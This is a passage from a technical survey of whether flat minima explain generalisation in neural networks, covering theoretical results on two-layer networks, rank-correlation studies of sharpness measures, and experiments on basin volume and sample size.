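with no biases and with m hidden units, where m is at least n. The activation satisfies σ(αz) = α^c σ(z) for positive α, so c is 1 for the ReLU and 2 for squaring. They measure sharpness by the trace.

They first remove the effect of rescaling by giving each hidden unit its flattest scale. Suppose θⱼ has length 1 and σ is the ReLU. If we multiply θⱼ by α and divide aⱼ by α, the unit contributes about

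α²/2 + aⱼ²d/(2α²)

to the trace. The minimum over α is |aⱼ|√d, so the flattest version of the network has a trace of about √d Σ|aⱼ|. Vardhan and colleagues show that for any interpolating minimum this is at least of order √d. For general c, the lower limit is of order d^(c/(c+1)) m^(−(c−1)/(c+1)).

They then consider interpolating networks whose hidden vectors are all nearly perpendicular to the true directions. These networks have a high population loss, and even at their best scale their trace exceeds the lower limit by a factor of at least order

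n^(c/(c+1)).

At n = 10,000 the factor is 100 for the ReLU and 464 for squared units. The factor comes from the size of the output weights a. Let U be the n-by-m matrix of hidden activations on the training set, so an exact fit to the labels y requires Ua = y. The matrix UUᵀ has one eigenvalue of order mn, and the others are of order m. If the labels line up with the eigenvector of the large eigenvalue, ‖a‖² can be as small as order 1/m. If the hidden units carry almost no information about the labels, the labels are spread over the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, and ‖a‖² is of order n/m.

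That result leaves open whether other bad networks could be among the flattest. Vardhan and colleagues rule this out, for one network at a time, under two main conditions:

- **Approximation.** A two-layer network with the same activation and bounded output weights matches the true function to within order m^(−½) n^(−½−ε₁), for some positive ε₁.
- **Noise.** The label noise has a standard deviation of at most order m^(−½) n^(−½−ε₂), for some positive ε₂.

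If an interpolating network has at least 2n hidden units and its output weights are close to the smallest possible, its excess population loss is at most of order n^(−min(½, ε₁, ε₂)), up to logarithmic factors.

The noise condition is strict. With m = 2n, n = 10,000 and labels of order 1, the noise must be below about 0.00007, ignoring constants. With more noise, every interpolating network must have large output weights to fit the part of the labels that no hidden unit explains, which makes good and bad networks equally sharp.

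### Why fairly flat is not enough

For the ReLU with n = d, the flattest networks have a trace of order √n, and some networks that generalise badly have a trace of order n. At n = 10,000 these traces are about 100 and 10,000, ignoring constants. No useful bound can cover every network with a trace of up to 10,000, because it would have to cover the bad ones too. Rescaling can also raise the trace of a good network to 10,000, so a network with that trace can have low or high test error.

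The guarantee also depends on the constant factor in the limit on the output weights. The proof requires every output weight to be at most √(ψ/φ)/m, up to a vanishing correction, where ψ is the mean square of the true function and φ is that of the activation. If the weights may be C times larger, the same proof bounds the population loss only by about (C² − 1)ψ/2. At C = 2 this bound is about 1.5ψ, three times the loss of a model that always outputs zero (ψ/2).

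Vardhan and colleagues found partial support for the theory in experiments with 100 input dimensions, 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units. They fixed the hidden vectors at a chosen degree of alignment with the true directions and solved for the output weights that gave the smallest trace. When the target was a sum of five units, the flattest networks had low population loss for every activation tested. Some of the flattest networks had high loss when the target was a single ReLU or a function that a two-layer network cannot approximate well.

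A more serious limit is that the theorems hold with high probability for a single network, not for all networks at once, as Vardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Training chooses the hidden vectors after seeing the sample, and for ReLU networks this can reverse the conclusion. With n = d, the training inputs are linearly independent, so for each example some hidden vector has a positive product with that input and a negative product with all the others. A network with one such unit per example can fit any labels.

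When the units are scaled to minimise the trace, it equals the average of 2‖xᵢ‖|yᵢ|, the smallest possible value for any interpolating ReLU network without biases. For noiseless labels y = relu(θ*·x), this is about 0.80√d. The true function, written as a single unit, has a trace of about √d, so the memorising network is flatter than the true function. The memorising network's average output on new inputs is at least about 0.2√n, which is 20 at n = 10,000, while the average label is 0.4. The theorem excludes this network only because its condition is on the output weights, and small output weights and a small trace stop being equivalent when the hidden vectors depend on the sample.

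The memorising networks of Wen and colleagues require every training input to be a corner of the convex hull of the sample. Vardhan and colleagues argue that such networks therefore do not arise with Gaussian inputs, but d random points in d dimensions always meet this requirement. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) also constructs memorising and generalising networks with the same trace, and finds that the generalising ones have smaller weights.

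The construction without biases fails when n is much larger than d. Any half-space through the origin then contains many of the training inputs, so a unit without a bias cannot isolate one of them. This is consistent with the d log d guarantee of Wen and colleagues.

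## Correlation studies across trained networks

The theorems that link flatness to low test error cover small models with known input distributions. For larger networks, most of the evidence comes from correlation studies. Researchers train many networks, measure the sharpness and test error of each, and check whether the two measures rank the networks in the same order.

### Comparing two rankings

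These studies usually measure the correlation between sharpness and test error with Kendall's τ. For every pair of networks, we check whether the sharper one also has the higher test error. If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs where it does minus the share where it does not. A τ of 0.5 means sharpness orders 75% of the pairs correctly, and a τ of 0 means it does no better than chance.

Small sets of networks give noisy scores. If sharpness and test error are unrelated, τ for M independent networks has a standard deviation of

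√[2(2M + 5) / (9M(M − 1))],

which is 0.10 for 50 networks and 0.05 for 200.

Even a high τ does not show that flatness lowers the error. The networks differ in their hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate, and one setting can change both sharpness and test error. A shared cause can also hide a correlation. Suppose three networks trained on unaltered images have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 6%, 7% and 8%. Three others, trained with data augmentation (random changes to the images, such as flips and crops), have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and test errors of 3%, 4% and 5%. Within each group, τ is 1. Across all six networks, the sharper network has the higher error in the 6 pairs within groups but the lower error in the 9 mixed pairs, so τ is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

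### Batch size

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar and colleagues found that networks trained with large batches had test accuracy up to 5% lower than those trained with small batches, and reached markedly sharper minima. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in training loss within a small box around the trained parameters, divided by one plus the loss at those parameters. They suggested that the gradient noise from small batches pushes the parameters out of sharp basins.

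But batch size also changes the number of updates. One pass through 50,000 examples takes 500 updates with batches of 100 and 10 with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) recounts that Keskar and colleagues also noticed that small-batch training ended further from the starting point. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later experiments that eliminated the accuracy gap by adjusting the number of updates. Other researchers raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy.

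These results show that large batches need not hurt test accuracy. Sharpness may still play a role, because longer training or larger steps may also have led to flatter minima.

### Seven hyperparameters at once

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) varied seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Three values of each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks, which they trained on CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped training when the cross-entropy reached 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone could have predicted which networks generalised better.

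"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" compared more than 40 measures with the gap between test and training error. The best measure of sharpness was the inverse of the size of the largest worst-case perturbation, relative to the size of each weight, that kept the training error at or below 10%. The inverse is larger for sharper minima because they tolerate only smaller perturbations.

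A second score, Ψ, is designed to reduce the influence of shared causes. It is calculated by taking τ among networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, averaging it over all settings of the other six, and then averaging over the seven hyperparameters. A measure based only on network depth would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
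| Bound with worst-case sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| PAC-Bayes bound with average sharpness | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Norm of the parameters | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Bound from the layers' spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| True gap plus noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The path norm is the square root of the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the squared product of the weights along each path. The spectral norm of a layer is its largest singular value. The bound built from spectral norms did worst, because networks with a higher bound tended to have a smaller gap. Weight-scaled sharpness did best. It scored higher than the true gap with added noise on Ψ, but well below it on τ, which also compares networks that differ in several settings.

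Ψ holds six hyperparameters fixed, but the seventh can still affect both sharpness and the gap. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also scored rules of thumb such as "a higher learning rate gives a smaller gap". Among networks that differed only in learning rate, weight-scaled sharpness scored 0.762 and the rule scored 0.733. For weight decay, the scores were 0.741 and 0.735 respectively. They therefore learned little from sharpness about the effect of these two settings that they could not have read off the settings themselves. For dropout, which switches off random units during training, the rule scored 0.969 and sharpness 0.148. Sharpness did better than the rules for the choice of optimiser and for width.

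Jiang and colleagues also measured how much knowing which of two networks has the sharper minimum helps predict which has the larger gap, once the values of up to two hyperparameters are known. Under the least favourable choice of hyperparameters, weight-scaled sharpness removed 5.4% of the uncertainty about which gap is larger, more than any other measure. If either order is equally likely, a guess that is right for 64% of pairs removes the same amount. Some association therefore remains after controlling for these hyperparameters. They could not fix all seven hyperparameters, because that leaves only one network for each combination.

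### What averages hide

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) objects to judging a measure by its average score. If a measure explains generalisation, it should order networks correctly in every environment, meaning every combination of experimental conditions. A measure that orders every pair of networks correctly in nine environments and incorrectly in a tenth has an average τ of 0.8, even though it is worse than chance in the tenth.

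"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" (Dziugaite et al., 2020) evaluated 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, using 1.6 million ranking evaluations, and scored each measure by its error in the environment where it did worst. No measure was robust by this standard, though some had low error in 90% of environments, especially on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

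Jiang and colleagues' scores show such a failure for the bound with worst-case sharpness, which has a respectable Ψ of 0.398 overall but scores −0.359 among networks that differ only in dropout. Judging a measure by its worst environment is harsh for a practical predictor, since a measure that works in 90% of environments may still be useful. But it is a fair test of the claim that flat minima generalise better as a rule.

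### Changing the optimiser

Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) found in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* that the choice of optimiser can also break the correlation. They produced good and bad networks in a different way, by training on correctly labelled images plus a varying number of wrongly labelled ones. Every network fitted the correct labels perfectly, but those that also had to fit many wrong labels did worse on the test set. One task was to classify 500 handwritten digits as 0–4 or 5–9, and the other was to classify 5,000 photographs as cars or cats.

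With ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), flatter networks generalised better, though with considerable scatter. In small fully connected networks, this correlation broke down under Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and under Entropy-SGD, which explicitly favours flat regions. These optimisers changed the flatness a lot but hardly changed the test accuracy. Under Adam, the correlation weakened less in a 50-layer residual network.

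Sharpness also depends on when it is measured. One network fitted all its training digits after 140 epochs, or passes through the data. Over another 1,000 epochs, its sharpness mostly continued to fall because its outputs were scaling up, although the classes it predicted did not change. Zhang and colleagues also rescaled the layers by a factor of 5.9 partway through training. The sharpness jumped, but further training soon brought it back down, which suggests that SGD tends to leave the artificially sharp points that rescaling creates.

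They proposed a different predictor, the probability P(f) that a randomly initialised network assigns a particular set of classes to the training and test images. It measures the volume of parameters that give the same predictions, so it belongs to the volume hypothesis. An old bound explains why it might work. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function f that fits all n training examples has an error rate of at most

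[log(1/P(f)) + log(1/δ)] / n.

For n = 500, P(f) = 10⁻⁵⁰ and δ = 0.05, this is 0.24. Log P(f) correlated closely with test error under all three optimisers.

Because these experiments used wrong labels, they provide limited evidence about ordinary training. A network that memorises wrong labels differs from one that does not in much more than sharpness, and Jiang and colleagues had warned that correlations obtained by corrupting labels may not hold for typical networks.

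### Transformers and fine-tuned models

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger models. They mainly measured the largest rise in loss when each weight can change by at most a fraction ρ of its own size, averaged over batches of 256 training examples. They computed this both with a network's raw outputs and after dividing the outputs by their standard deviation across the classes, which removes the effect of scaling up the outputs.

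The first set consisted of 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with different amounts of augmentation, weight decay and dropout. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, a range wide enough for a good predictor to show a clear correlation. With normalised outputs, sharpness separated the networks trained with dropout or a similar method from the others, but it did not separate networks with low test error from those with high test error. Without normalisation, the flattest networks tended to have the highest test error.

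The second set was 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. All but the original had been trained further on ImageNet. Sharpness did not predict which versions did best on ordinary ImageNet test images. The flatter models did consistently worse on sketches, artistic renditions and unusually hard photographs. The learning rate is a likely reason. A high rate leads to flatter minima but also alters the features CLIP learned from its much larger original dataset, and those features help with unfamiliar images.

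The third set was 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same sentence pairs and differing only in their random seed. Because they shared the same hyperparameters, these could not create or mask a correlation. The copies performed almost equally well on ordinary test data, but their error rates ranged from 45% to 95% on one test designed to expose shortcuts. The correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04, well within the chance variation of 0.10 for 50 networks.

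These sets differ from the earlier studies in architecture, dataset size and how closely the networks fit their training data. To separate these explanations, Andriushchenko and colleagues returned to CIFAR-10 and trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers. They varied the learning rate, the strength of SAM, the data augmentation and the use of mixup, which trains on blends of two images. They kept only networks with a training error of at most 1%.

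Among residual networks with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharper networks had clearly higher test error. Across all the residual networks, τ was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for the other. The pattern resembles the earlier example with six networks. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within a group, and without output normalisation τ was −0.68. Tests of 12 definitions of sharpness at several radii led to similar conclusions.

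This explains much of the disagreement with Jiang and colleagues, who left out data augmentation because many networks trained with it could not reach the required training loss. They therefore never varied one of the settings for which the correlation later failed. Andriushchenko and colleagues also point out that learning rate, batch size, momentum and, in networks with normalisation layers, weight decay all change the amount of noise in SGD. If sharpness correlates with test error across several of these settings, the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to several independent ones.

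### A model in which the right measure depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues also analysed a model small enough to show why no single measure of sharpness should work everywhere. Its output is

f(x) = Σ uᵢvᵢxᵢ,

so it has two weights for each input coordinate, and its predictions depend only on the products βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Let the training loss be ½‖Xβ − y‖², where each row of X is one example. At an interpolating minimum, if every column of X has length 1, the trace of the Hessian is Σ (uᵢ² + vᵢ²). If the columns are also perpendicular, the top eigenvalue is the largest of the terms uᵢ² + vᵢ².

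Rescaling changes both quantities. To prevent this, we can scale perturbations of uᵢ by √|uᵢ/vᵢ| and perturbations of vᵢ by √|vᵢ/uᵢ|. The contribution of coordinate i to the trace becomes

vᵢ² |uᵢ/vᵢ| + uᵢ² |vᵢ/uᵢ| = 2|βᵢ|.

The rescaled trace, which determines the average-case sharpness, is twice the ℓ₁ norm of β (the sum of its absolute coefficients). The rescaled top eigenvalue, which determines the worst-case sharpness, is twice the largest absolute coefficient. Keeping the ℓ₁ norm small favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients, while keeping the largest absolute coefficient small favours solutions that spread the weight evenly.

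For example, if two training examples have inputs (1/√2, 1, 0) and (1/√2, 0, 1) and both labels are 1, the solutions (√2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both fit exactly.

| Solution β | Rescaled trace | Rescaled top eigenvalue | Trace with perturbations proportional to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.41, 0, 0) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 4 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The first solution is flatter when measured by the rescaled trace, and the second is flatter when measured by the rescaled top eigenvalue. The first is correct if the labels depend only on the first coordinate, and the second is correct if they depend on the other two, so which measure favors the correct solution depends on the labels. The usual form of adaptive sharpness, in which perturbations are proportional to the weights, gives a trace of 2Σβᵢ² and cannot distinguish the two solutions.

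The columns of X cannot all be perpendicular when there are more coordinates than examples, so the formula for the top eigenvalue is not exact in general, although it holds for both solutions here. The formula for the trace holds whenever the columns have length 1.

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such models on a problem with 200 coordinates, 90% of which had a true coefficient of zero. The rescaled trace, with a τ of about 0.8, predicted the test loss better than the ordinary trace. The rescaled top eigenvalue could rank the models in the opposite order from the rescaled trace. They could tell which measure to use only because they knew the true solution was sparse, and nobody has comparable knowledge about photographs or text.

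### Picking the best measure afterwards

If the right measure depends on the data, researchers can try many measures and report the one that fits, so some of the resulting correlation may be luck. With 30 independent networks and 16 independent measures unrelated to test error, the best τ will be about 0.23 on average. With 2,187 networks, the best of 40 such measures would reach only about 0.03, so chance cannot explain the high scores in the study by Jiang and colleagues. But a large sample does not prevent researchers from selecting a measure that suits the particular settings varied in a study.

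This is a concern for *Rényi Sharpness*, which measures how unevenly the curvature of a layer is spread over its directions. We divide each eigenvalue of the layer's Hessian by their sum, which gives proportions pₖ, and compute

(1/(1 − α)) log Σ pₖ^α.

This is the Rényi entropy of order α, and the sharpness is its negative. For the eigenvalues 5, 1 and 0 of the toy model, treated as one layer, the entropy is 0.56 at α = 0.5 and 0.38 at α = 1.5. Doubling every eigenvalue changes neither value, so rescaling whole layers does not affect the sharpness, and the sharpness does not measure how curved the loss is overall.

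Zhang, Sun and Liu tested this measure on residual networks and vision transformers, varying the learning rate, optimiser and weight decay. It had a stronger rank correlation with the gap than the trace, the norm of the weights and several other measures did. However, they varied α and plotted the version with the highest correlation. They gave two of the competing measures a similar advantage by searching over 13 radii, but the trace has no such parameter to adjust.

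The choice of α is defended with a rule based on the shape of the spectrum, which puts α below 1 if the larger eigenvalues form separate clusters and above 1 if they do not. The best α agreed with the rule in 1,451 of 1,630 cases, or 89%. This is encouraging, but the rule only determines whether the best α should be above or below 1, and the same experiments were used both to compute the correlations and to test the rule. A stronger test would fix α in advance and apply it to new networks.

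Bennett (2026), in *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, compares sharpness with a predictor he calls weakness, which does not depend on the parameters. Weakness is roughly the number of ways to complete what the network has learned that remain compatible with its function. Across 100 networks with the same architecture and training, generalisation on handwritten digits had a correlation of 0.374 with weakness and −0.226 with sharpness. On images of clothing, the correlation with weakness was 0.384.

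Bennett concludes that flat minima were never the explanation, but these figures only weakly support that. If generalisation here means test accuracy, the flat-minima hypothesis predicts the negative correlation with sharpness. Weakness correlated more strongly with generalisation, but a correlation from 100 networks has a standard error of about 0.1, so a difference of 0.15 in strength could be due to chance. Both correlations are also modest, since even the stronger one, 0.374, corresponds to only 14% of the variance. Bennett also relies on the rescaling argument, which does not apply to measures that rescaling leaves unchanged.

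### Pairing sharpness with complexity

To test sharpness together with complexity, Cheng and colleagues paired each of four sharpness measures with each of four complexity measures and compared the sixteen pairs. The sharpness measures were the trace and top eigenvalue of the adaptive Hessian, and versions of both based on the actual change in loss when each weight moves by a sizeable fraction of its value. The complexity measures were the parameter norm, the path norm, the product of the layers' spectral norms, and the function norm. The function norm is the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of images after subtracting each image's average output.

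They kept between 24 and 58 well-trained networks for each of twelve combinations of dataset, architecture and optimiser. For five of these combinations, the table gives the percentage of pairs of networks that each measure put in the wrong order. The finite rise is the average rise in loss when noise is added to each weight with a standard deviation of half the weight's size. The last column includes only pairs that the finite rise and the function norm put in the same order.

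| Networks | Adaptive trace | Finite rise | Function norm | Finite rise and function norm together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SGD | 55.4 | 13.3 | 25.7 | 1.5 |
| VGG13, SGD | 63.3 | 21.2 | 24.1 | 2.8 |
| Wide ResNet, SGD | 46.0 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | 84.8 | 26.6 | 12.0 | 9.4 |
| Wide ResNet without batch normalisation, SGD | 58.1 | 46.3 | 29.1 | 31.3 |

The size of the perturbation mattered most, and usually much more than the choice between the trace and the top eigenvalue. Curvature exactly at the minimum did no better than guessing for most of these networks. For the vision transformers, it ranked 84.8% of pairs wrongly (τ = −0.70), close to the τ of −0.68 that Andriushchenko and colleagues had found for transformers on CIFAR-10. With the larger noise, τ was 0.47 for the same vision transformers.

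A larger perturbation also made the results less sensitive to the optimiser. When Cheng and colleagues combined the adaptive trace with the function norm for ResNet18, the pair was wrong in 1.2% of comparisons under SGD and 44.1% under AdamW, a variant of Adam. When they replaced the trace with the finite rise, the figures were 1.5% and 3.6%. The breakdown that Zhang and colleagues saw under Adam may therefore have come partly from measuring too close to the minimum.

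The very low percentages in the last column overstate the benefit of combining two measures, because the method makes no prediction when they disagree. If one measure is wrong for a fraction a of pairs, the other for a fraction b, and their errors are independent, the error rate on pairs where they agree is

ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)].

This gives 5.0% for ResNet18, compared with an observed 1.5%, and 4.7% for the vision transformer, compared with an observed 9.4%. Much of the improvement over a single measure therefore comes from leaving out the doubtful pairs.

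Cheng and colleagues also fitted the gap as a weighted sum of the two measures, a method that uses every network. In eleven of the twelve combinations, the finite rise and the function norm explained between 70% and 97% of the variance in the gap. When they pooled four architectures and two optimisers, the figure fell to 32%, although the two measures were still wrong in only 6.6% of the comparisons where they agreed.

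Selection is less of a concern here than for a measure with a freely chosen α, because the same pair did well in eleven combinations, with an error rate on agreeing pairs of at most 12.8% in each. But Cheng and colleagues examined several noise levels on the same networks, so the advantage of the largest noise level still needs to be tested on new networks.

Their definition of the gap, the difference between test and training loss, may also favour the function norm, because cross-entropy grows with the size of the outputs on misclassified examples. In a two-class problem, doubling the output on such an example from −5 to −10 raises its loss from about 5 to about 10 without adding an error. A network with larger outputs can therefore have a larger gap in loss at the same error rate. Jiang and colleagues measured the gap in error rates, and Andriushchenko and colleagues mostly used the test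 error, so the results are not directly comparable.

The sweeps varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, which all affect the noise in SGD. They did not vary augmentation or mixup, so they do not show whether a large perturbation and a complexity term would also restore the correlation across training recipes. No pair of measures worked well for the wide residual network without batch normalisation. The best of the sixteen was wrong for 27.7% of the network pairs on which its two measures agreed, hardly better than the function norm alone, which was wrong for 29.1% of all network pairs.

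## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

The correlation studies mostly compared networks trained on the same number of examples. In most experiments that vary this number, networks trained on more data reach sharper minima, even though more data is one of the surest ways to lower test error. This is the opposite of what we would expect if low test error went with flatness.

### Basin volume

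Several of these experiments measure flatness by the volume of a minimum's basin, the surrounding region of parameter space where the training loss stays below a threshold such as 0.1. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, estimated this volume by drawing random directions and measuring the distance r from the minimum to the edge of the basin along each one. A ball of radius r in p dimensions has a volume proportional to r^p, so the estimate is

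V ≈ ω_p × (average of r^p over the directions),

where ω_p is the volume of a ball of radius 1.

Because width is raised to the power p, small differences in width become enormous differences in volume. Fan and colleagues classified handwritten digits from MNIST with a network of about 235,000 parameters. If one basin of this network is 1% wider than another in every direction, its volume is about 10^1,000 times as large.

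For the same reason, the longest sampled radius accounts for almost all of the average. A small basin can look large if a sampled direction happens to line up with a rare long axis, but more often none does and the estimate is far too small. For example, suppose an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions has radius 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. A random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the boundary to about 1.41. The ellipsoid's true volume is that of a ball of radius 3.16, so a typical estimate is too small by a factor of about 10^350. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* shows that the estimate is in effect a lower bound, since the chance of overestimating by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^−m.

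In a quadratic basin with zero loss at the bottom and threshold t, a random direction reaches the edge at about

r = √(2tp / trace(H)).

The estimate therefore mostly reflects the trace of the Hessian, although the true volume depends on the determinant. We can read the experiments below as measurements of the average rise in loss at a finite distance.

The method also counts only points that a straight line can reach without leaving the basin, so it misses most of a bending valley such as the curve ab = 2 in the toy model. Its volume estimate depends on the scale of the weights, too. Fan and colleagues show that rescaling does not matter in a model with two weights, where the stretch in one direction cancels the shrinkage in the other. But layers usually have different numbers of weights, so the changes do not cancel. In the MNIST network, doubling the weights of the first layer and halving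 those of the second leaves the function unchanged but multiplies the volume by more than 10^50,000. To limit this effect, Fan and colleagues scaled the noise on each weight by the norm of its layer or convolutional filter.

### Minima that fit wrong labels

Huang and colleagues defended the volume hypothesis by arguing that a search through parameter space is more likely to end in a large basin than in a small one, and that the minima with large basins are the ones that generalise.

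Ordinary training rarely finds bad minima, so to test this they made some by adding a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on a second set of images. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, a network trained this way still classified every original training image correctly, but its test accuracy was 28.2%, compared with 97.1% after ordinary training. Using 3,000 random directions and a threshold of 0.1, they found that the good minima had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of the bad ones. In a network with 270,000 parameters, about the size of the one they used for CIFAR-10, a 9% longer radius produces that ratio.

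The "poisoned" network in this comparison had to fit the second set of images as well as the first, so its basin may be small because of the extra constraints rather than because it generalises badly. Adding correctly labelled examples would separate the two explanations, because they also add constraints but improve generalisation.

### Correct labels also shrink the basin

Fan and colleagues trained networks on subsets of several datasets, ranging from 0.1% of the examples to all of them. They measured every network's basin using the loss on a small subset, which for MNIST was as small as 60 images. All the networks fitted those 60 images, so each was at or near a minimum of the same loss. The threshold was again 0.1. They used 500 random directions per network and averaged the results over ten seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the choice of examples.

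When basins were measured on the loss of the small sample, the networks trained on that sample had the largest basins and the worst test accuracy. On MNIST, their accuracy was 67.5%, while networks trained on all 60,000 images reached 97.7% and had smaller basins. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 19.7% and 52.8%, and the less accurate networks again had the larger basins.

On the 60 MNIST images, the mean and shortest radii generally ranked the networks in the same order as the longest radius did, so the order did not depend on a few unusual directions. The trend also held with a threshold of 0.01, with only 50 directions, with noise that was not scaled by layer, with convolutional networks, and with training by SGD or SAM.

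Part of the difference may come from the scale of the outputs, which Fan and colleagues did not normalise. If the loss is cross-entropy, a network trained on only 60 images may have a wider basin because it classifies them with larger margins. But training the MNIST networks for many more epochs, which should also increase the margins, changed the volumes only slightly.

Whether sharper minima go with better or worse test accuracy depends on how the minima were obtained. Fan and colleagues also repeated the poisoning experiment and found that wrongly labelled examples shrank the basin more than the same number of correctly labelled ones. Even about 3% of extra data with wrong labels made a noticeable difference. When they kept the training set fixed and varied only the batch size, smaller batches gave larger basins and better test accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues had found.

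### One sample or several

A small example shows why the flattest minimum on a small sample can be the wrong one. We use the model of Andriushchenko and colleagues with two input coordinates, f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, and let y = x₁ be the correct rule. The first training example is x = (2, 1) with y = 2. The products β = (u₁v₁, u₂v₂) can be (1, 0), which is the correct rule, or (0, 2), which fits the example using the wrong coordinate. For each solution, we choose the weights that minimize the trace. We then add a second example, x = (1, 0) with y = 1.

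| Solution β | Trace on the first example | Trace on both examples |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), wrong coordinate | 4 | not a fit (loss 0.25) |
| (1, 0), correct rule | 8 | 5 |

With one example, the wrong solution is the flattest of all interpolating minima, and the correct rule is twice as sharp. Adding the second example eliminates the wrong solution and leaves the correct rule as the only fit, but the correct rule's sharpness does not fall below 4.

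If we measured each solution only on the sample that selects it, we would compare a trace of 4 with a trace of 5. Both the parameters and the loss differ between those measurements, since adding the second example lowers the trace of the correct rule itself from 8 to 5. To test whether flatness identifies the better of two minima, we have to measure both on the same sample. A comparison across samples shows how the minima that training finds change with n, and they can get sharper without generalising better. For example, networks that interpolate noisy labels in one dimension also get sharper as n grows.

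### How volume changes with sample size

Fan and colleagues also compared networks trained on different samples, measuring each network on the loss of its own training set. For the image datasets, the longest radius followed a power law, n^α, over three orders of magnitude.

| Network | α | Test accuracy with 0.1% of the data | With all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 67.5% | 97.7% |
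| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | 23.0% | 75.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.37 | 63.9% | 88.2% |

At α = −0.18, using a thousand times as much data reduces the radius to about 28% of its original value. For the MNIST network, this divides the volume by roughly 10^129,000.

Fan and colleagues noticed that architectures with better accuracy tend to have exponents closer to zero. This holds within MNIST and within CIFAR-10, but Fashion-MNIST has the most negative exponent and a fairly high accuracy. The exponent also depends on the method. For the fully connected MNIST network, it changes from −0.18 to −0.26 with a threshold of 0.01, and to −0.09 without layer scaling.

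Two tasks did not follow the pattern: separating the arms of a spiral known as the swiss roll, and arithmetic modulo 97 with a loss threshold of 0.01. With large enough training sets, networks trained on even more data sometimes had larger basins than the network trained on the sample itself. In those cases the flatter minima generalised better, as the flat-minima hypothesis predicts, but training on the sample alone did not find them. The differences were no larger than those between seeds.

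When Fan and colleagues added data to the loss, the volume of a given minimum almost always shrank. The exception was a network trained on an MNIST subset with unequal class sizes. The volume of its minimum grew as they restored the original imbalance by adding examples to a small, balanced sample.

### Counting all the networks that fit

Fan and colleagues argue that the results on the swiss roll and modular arithmetic need not contradict the volume hypothesis, because many small basins may have more total volume than a few large ones. If so, measuring individual basins cannot settle whether the hypothesis is true.

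Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated the total volume instead. They used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1, so volume became a count of networks. Their algorithm walks at random through the possible weights and penalises each combination of training and test accuracy more heavily with each visit. From the accumulated penalties, they estimated how many networks have each combination. The table gives the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training image, for the smallest architecture on MNIST.

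| Training images | Typical network that fits | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

With 30 images, gradient descent found unusually good networks among those that fit the data, so it clearly did not choose among them in proportion to their number. The advantage fell from 30 to 13.5 percentage points as the sample grew, and it also shrank in most of the other settings. Pakman and colleagues conclude that volume explains more of generalisation when data are plentiful, which would reconcile earlier studies that had reached opposite conclusions with small and large samples.

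The trend is less clear in relative terms. With 30 training images from MNIST, the typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The experiment stops at 600 images and covers only networks with two-valued weights.

### The top eigenvalue and the shape of the data

Theory does not give a single answer for how λmax should change with n. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derived the Hessian spectrum for linear networks with L layers and squared loss. They assume that the inputs vary equally in every direction, that n is at least the input dimension d, and that neighbouring layers have matching singular values. At an exact fit,

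λmax = L · s_X^(1/L) · s_Y^(1−1/L),

where s_X and s_Y are the largest eigenvalues of XᵀX/n and YᵀY/n, and the rows of X and Y are the inputs and targets. With L = 2, s_X = 1 and s_Y = 4, this gives 4, the value at the flattest interpolating minimum of the toy model.

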